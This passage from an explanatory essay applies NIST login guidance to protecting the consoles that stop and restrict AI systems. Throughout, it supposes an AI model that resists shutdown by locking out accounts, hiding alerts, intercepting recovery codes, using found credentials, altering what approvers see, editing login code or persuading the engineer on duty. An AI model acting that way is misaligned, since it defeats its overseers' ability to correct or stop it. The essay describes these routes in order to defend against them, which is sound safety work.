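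Both numbers are much shorter than the keys in normal use, and Scientific American describes the 862-bit one as tiny compared with those in modern cryptography. The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a random 74-bit key. That is slightly less than the 77.5 bits of six random words and far less than the 112 bits that NIST requires of cryptographic keys. By the usual estimate, a 2048-bit RSA key provides about 112 bits, so breaking one by the same method would take hundreds of billions of times as much work.

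Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November the agents and cryptographers reduced the cost of forging signatures for these keys, which some older systems still use. The agents also found a cheaper way to factor the keys. A forged signature could make altered monitoring software look like an approved update. Kovacs and Ivezic both considered 2048-bit keys still out of reach.

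Operators shouldn't rely on that for long. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Those ought to include the systems that oversee AI models.

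Researchers are testing the newer algorithms too. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines a new attack on the kind of mathematics behind several of these standards. The attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than already impractical earlier attacks. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also recommends building systems so that operators can quickly replace any scheme, which fits the lesson that Petitcolas draws from Kerckhoffs.

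None of this is a reason to go back to memorable secrets. The attacks on RSA exploit the link between a public key and its private key. A memorable password would still be guessable, and it normally travels to the login page over a connection that also relies on public-key cryptography. If that cryptography failed, an attacker could read the password in transit. Operators instead need to replace old algorithms and short keys, even if that means buying security keys that can run the new algorithms.

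### Failed attempts and lockout

If each successful login resets the count of failed attempts, as NIST recommends, a patient guesser could stay below the limit for months. A separate count that never resets could catch this if it alerts a person after a few unexplained failures. The alert should go somewhere the model can't read or change. If it goes to an inbox that an AI assistant sorts, the assistant could archive it before anyone sees it.

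The limit also creates a risk, because anyone who can reach the login page can enter wrong passwords until the account locks. Temoshok and colleagues describe this as a denial-of-service attack. A thief usually gains little by locking someone out, but a model trying to avoid a shutdown would gain a lot without having to guess the password.

Security keys are much less vulnerable to this. The device normally counts the wrong PINs itself, so nobody can use up the ten attempts without access to the device or to the computer it is plugged into. Putting the login page for the stop control on a network that the model can't reach also helps.

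### Approval by two people

Suppose any one of twenty overseers can approve an action. At the 5% rate from the university phishing experiment, a deceptive message has a 64% chance of succeeding with at least one of them. If two of the twenty must approve the action, the chance is 26%. If only five people can approve it and two must agree, the chance falls to about 2%.

Two-person approval also helps against dishonest insiders. Temoshok and colleagues accept that a login system can do almost nothing about a user who willingly helps an attacker. If every sensitive action needs a second person's approval, the insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

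The figures hold only if the two people decide independently, which they may not do. If both read the same summary written by the model, one false statement could persuade them both. The second person may also approve the action just because the first one has. Each approver should therefore see the actual change, displayed by software that the model can't alter.

One person should be able to stop the system, because waiting for a second, who may be asleep or on a plane, could be dangerous in an emergency. Restarting the system, loosening its limits or registering a new security key should require two people. An unnecessary stop can also do harm, for example if a hospital relies on the system, so the operator needs enough approvers to restart it quickly.

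### Recovery without personal questions

In many login systems, Temoshok and colleagues write, the weak point is the procedure for people who have lost their usual way of logging in. They recognise four general methods of recovery, none of which uses personal questions:

- a random code that the user saved earlier, usually on paper
- a code that the service sends to the user's address or phone
- a code that the service sends to a trusted contact
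- a repeat of the original identity check

A saved recovery code must have at least 64 random bits, and it works only once. For accounts that require two proofs of identity, the user needs two codes from different methods, one code and a remaining authenticator, or a new identity check. If the user originally proved her identity in person at the strictest level, recovering an AAL3 account requires a comparison with the fingerprint, face or other biometric recorded then. The service must also notify the user of every recovery so that she can report any she didn't request.

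Some of these methods work poorly against a model that reads email. A recovery code sent by email can remain valid for 24 hours, and an assistant with access to the inbox could read it first and then hide the notification. Codes sent to a colleague's inbox have the same weakness. For oversight accounts, it is better to keep printed codes in a safe and check identity in person. A phone call is a poor substitute because a help-desk worker who recognises a caller's voice is doing a less careful version of much the same comparison as voice biometrics, which NIST does not allow services to use.

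Meeting in person is slow, especially for staff who work remotely. Temoshok and colleagues accept that recovery may involve long waits. A spare key makes the wait tolerable, because the overseer can keep working until she gets a replacement.

### Machine credentials and secrets the model can read

In most of the 2026 break-ins, the models used credentials they had found, so harder-to-guess credentials would not have helped. Operators can limit the damage by giving each machine credential a narrow purpose and making it expire soon. A monitoring program that only needs to read logs should not have a token that can also delete them. If a token expires after an hour, a model that finds it in last month's files cannot use it.

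Temoshok and colleagues warn that an access token, which lets a program act for a user, may remain valid long after the user has left, so services must not treat it as evidence that the user is present. Replacing tokens every hour requires a service that issues them, and a program usually needs a longer-lived credential to request them. That credential should be kept in protected hardware or on a machine the model can't use.

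It is better still if the model never finds a credential, which requires operators to keep secrets out of code, chat, documents, logs and anything an AI assistant saves to its memory. Software can search for strings that look like keys, but it would probably miss a message that describes a password as "the usual one, with the new year at the end".

Deleting a message that contains a secret isn't enough, because the model may already have read it. NIST requires services to force a password change when there is evidence that the password has been compromised. For an oversight secret, it is sensible to treat its appearance in any file the model can read as such evidence. This is inconvenient, since people usually put a password in a shared document so that a colleague can find it at night.

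### Where the attacker differs from NIST's examples

The threats that Temoshok and colleagues list come from people and the software they use. Their examples include a stolen phone, a colleague who asks for a password on the boss's behalf, a caller who pretends to be an administrator, malicious code on a computer, and a support worker who helps an attacker. Most of the defences would work just as well against an AI model, but some of the assumptions behind them would not hold.

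An impostor tends to look unusual, so Temoshok and colleagues suggest that services watch for a strange location, a suspicious network address or a change in typing rhythm. But an AI agent on the company's own servers or the overseer's laptop has the expected location and address.

The guideline also treats software that uses a person's login without their consent as a sign of a compromised computer. But a company may deliberately let an AI agent control an employee's browser. If she has already logged in to the oversight console there, the agent can use the console until the session ends without her password or security key. The operator can require a new touch of the key for every sensitive action, but the agent might still alter what the employee sees before she touches it. It is safer for her to use the console on a separate computer that has no AI agent.

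The rules protect a login service mainly against people who don't control it. If an AI agent maintains the service's code or servers, it might be able to change the login check without having to pass it. Changes to the login system therefore need the same two-person approval as changes to the AI system's limits.

### An off-switch console, redesigned

At a hypothetical company, eight engineers share the password to a web console that can stop an AI system, restart it and change its limits. The password is Kestrel-2024, the name of an old project followed by a year. It appears in a chat channel and in the emergency instructions, and the help desk gives it to any caller who knows an engineer's staff number. The AI system can read the chat and the shared documents.

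The model can read the instructions, so it doesn't need to guess. If it did have to guess and worked out the pattern, a company with 40 projects in ten years would give it 400 combinations of project and year to try. If these are equally likely, 100 guesses would have a 25% chance of including the right one.

The table shows what each change does about the three ways a secret can fail.

| Change | Guessing | Finding | Giving it away |
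|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the password with six random words | Chance within 100 guesses falls from 25% to about 1 in 2 × 10²¹ | No improvement while it is in the instructions | No improvement |
| 2. Give each engineer a personal account and two security keys | No password to guess, and a PIN needs the device | No copy of the private key in any document | No password to tell, though an engineer could still act on a false message |
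| 3. Let one person stop the system, but require two to restart it or change its limits | One guessed PIN and stolen device can't loosen the limits | One stolen device can't loosen the limits | Deceiving one engineer isn't enough to loosen the limits |
| 4. Replace help-desk resets with printed codes and identity checks in person | No staff number or personal answer to guess | Codes are in a safe | A caller can't obtain access by phone |
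| 5. Give the program that carries out the stop a one-hour token that can do nothing else | The token is random | A found token soon expires and can't restart the system | A token that someone pastes into a chat soon expires |
| 6. Move the console to a separate network and computers without AI agents | The model can't reach the login page | The model can't read the console's files or use an open session | No improvement |

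The first change is the easiest, so a company might be tempted to make only that one. It prevents guessing, but the easiest way to get the passphrase remains, because somebody will probably paste the new one into the same instructions. The second change makes the shared passphrase unnecessary. It also lets the company see who did what, and cancel one engineer's keys when she leaves without changing the other seven engineers' keys.

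With the fifth change, the program can't stop anything in an emergency if the service that issues tokens has failed. One solution is to make the AI system need new permission every hour to keep running. Withholding permission would then stop it, although this might take up to an hour. A fault could also stop the system unnecessarily, so this approach suits some systems better than others.

The company also needs a way to stop the system if the console itself fails, such as a switch that cuts the servers' power or network connection. The NIST guideline doesn't cover access to buildings, so the switch needs its own locks and its own list of people who may use it. The engineers should practise with both the console and the switch, including at night and when the person who usually does it is away. During these exercises, they should check whether the redesigned console takes much longer to use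 than the old password did.

The model could still persuade the engineer on duty that she doesn't need to stop it. She would have a working key and the right to use it, but no reason to think anything was wrong. She therefore needs to see what the model is doing through logs and monitoring tools that it can't change.
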